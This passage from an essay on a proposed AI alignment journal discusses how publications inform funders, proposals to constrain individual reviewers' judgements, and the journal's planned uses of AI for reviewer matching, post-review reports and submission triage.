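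The scope the editors later published includes decision theory, agent foundations and moral philosophy. So a philosophical subject is no obstacle, but an author who is still unclear about the argument would struggle to make it precise enough to be wrong. The team's worry about softness is reasonable, since a certificate from a journal that nobody respects would be useless to the mathematician too.

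### What a publication would tell a funder

The journal's founders want to make the best alignment research easier for outsiders, including funders, to recognise. This could most help people without connections, because a paper reviewed by strangers can partly make up for a lack of references. A reviewer abstract could also save grantmakers a lot of work, since it takes a few minutes to read and helps them decide what to ask about.

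One favourable review helped MIRI get its larger grant. An abstract like Herrmann's could likewise help a researcher who is looking for funding, as Demski was in 2024.

Once a respected journal exists, funders may start to hold it against applicants if they haven't published there. How much a missing paper should count against them depends on the kind of project. Suppose a funder thinks half of all theorists do good work, and that, on framework-driven projects, 60% of the good theorists and 10% of the others publish a paper within a year. After a year, a theorist on such a project has an 86% chance of being good if she has a paper and a 31% chance if she doesn't. Suppose also that exploratory projects take longer to produce anything publishable, so only 15% of the good theorists and 3% of the others have a paper after a year. An unpublished exploratory theorist then still has a 47% chance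 of being good, close to the initial 50%, and a funder who used the 31% figure for her would be far too pessimistic.

The journal can't prevent that mistake, because funders and employers decide how much publications count. A funder could avoid it by asking what the applicant has written, published or not, and reading the best piece.

Review may also be less useful than its supporters hope. In the discussion of an earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, a commenter with several physics publications said that the only useful thing a reviewer had ever pointed out was a typo in an equation, and that the other comments had been gatekeeping. The Alignment Journal pays for careful reports partly to avoid this, but researchers with unfinished work would still do a lot of polishing before anyone read it.

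### Limiting what one reviewer can decide

A reviewer who calls a paper unimportant can do a lot of damage without having to support the claim. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can verify judgements of novelty or significance when a decision is made, and that adding reviewers or training them better doesn't change this. They propose that someone else check an important judgement before it influences the decision.

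Under their scheme, a paper's critic doesn't also turn the criticism into a score. A second evaluator checks whether the evidence supports the criticism, whether the critic has understood the paper, and whether the fault is serious enough to affect the outcome. Authors can contest the judgement, and if it later proves poorly supported, the record shows both the judgement and its correction.

Wang and colleagues wrote mainly about large computer-science conferences and tried the scheme on just one borderline submission. In one half of the trial, ChatGPT wrote a critique, and all four people who checked it found this easier than ordinary reviewing. In the other half, ChatGPT scored and scrutinised human-written reviews, and the experienced conference official who made the decision found deciding neither clearly harder nor easier than usual. The trial showed that people can carry out the procedure,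 but one submission isn't enough to tell whether it leads to better decisions.

A check like this could have helped MIRI when one reviewer wrote that a graduate student could derive a paper's main results in a day or two. A second evaluator could have asked whether that was true and whether difficulty was the right standard. But the check could also work against exploratory research. A critic can usually point to a gap on a particular page, while a reviewer who thinks a rough idea is promising may have little evidence to cite. If the funder discounts every unsupported judgement, that reviewer could lose more influence than the critic.

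The ODYSSEY instructions told reviewers to describe a specific deficiency instead of calling something weak. The Alignment Journal does something similar for accepted papers through a reviewer abstract, but readers never see one for a rejected paper, and the journal doesn't name that paper's reviewers. Its founders admit that a reviewer could still get a good paper rejected unfairly without being exposed. To guard against this, authors can appeal to the full board of senior editors. The journal could also give rejected authors a short private version of the reviewer abstract, which they could show to funders.

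### Where the journal would use AI

The Alignment Journal plans to let authors and reviewers use AI freely, as long as reviewers disclose it and everyone takes responsibility for what they submit. The journal itself first wants to use language models to find reviewers. Standard matching software infers which topics are related partly from citations, so it may miss the connection between two groups that study the same problem in different words and never cite each other. A language model could detect that connection. For the mathematician, it might find a philosopher of biology who has written about goals in animals and has never heard of the Alignment Forum.

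The journal also expects to give reviewers an AI report on each paper, but only after they have submitted their own reports, so that the AI report doesn't anchor them. Lane and colleagues' experiments on shared scores support that order.

A test at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, suggests that such reports are better at finding technical errors than at judging a paper's importance. All 22,977 papers that went to full review received one AI review, with no score, for under $1 each. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with the biggest advantage in spotting technical errors. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact. On this evidence, an AI report would help the debate team check its lemmas but might be a poor guide to why the mathematician's question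 matters, though newer models may be better at such judgements.

The journal is building a tool for editors' first check of submissions, which flags errors an editor can quickly confirm. If it proves accurate, the journal may let it return papers automatically. Authors could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any real problem, so the tool would have less power than the one CRANE used to reject half its applications. Among other things, it would check whether a paper fails to address standard counterarguments. An author who thinks the standard arguments rest on a confused concept might trigger that warning often, and would need an editor willing to read the reply.
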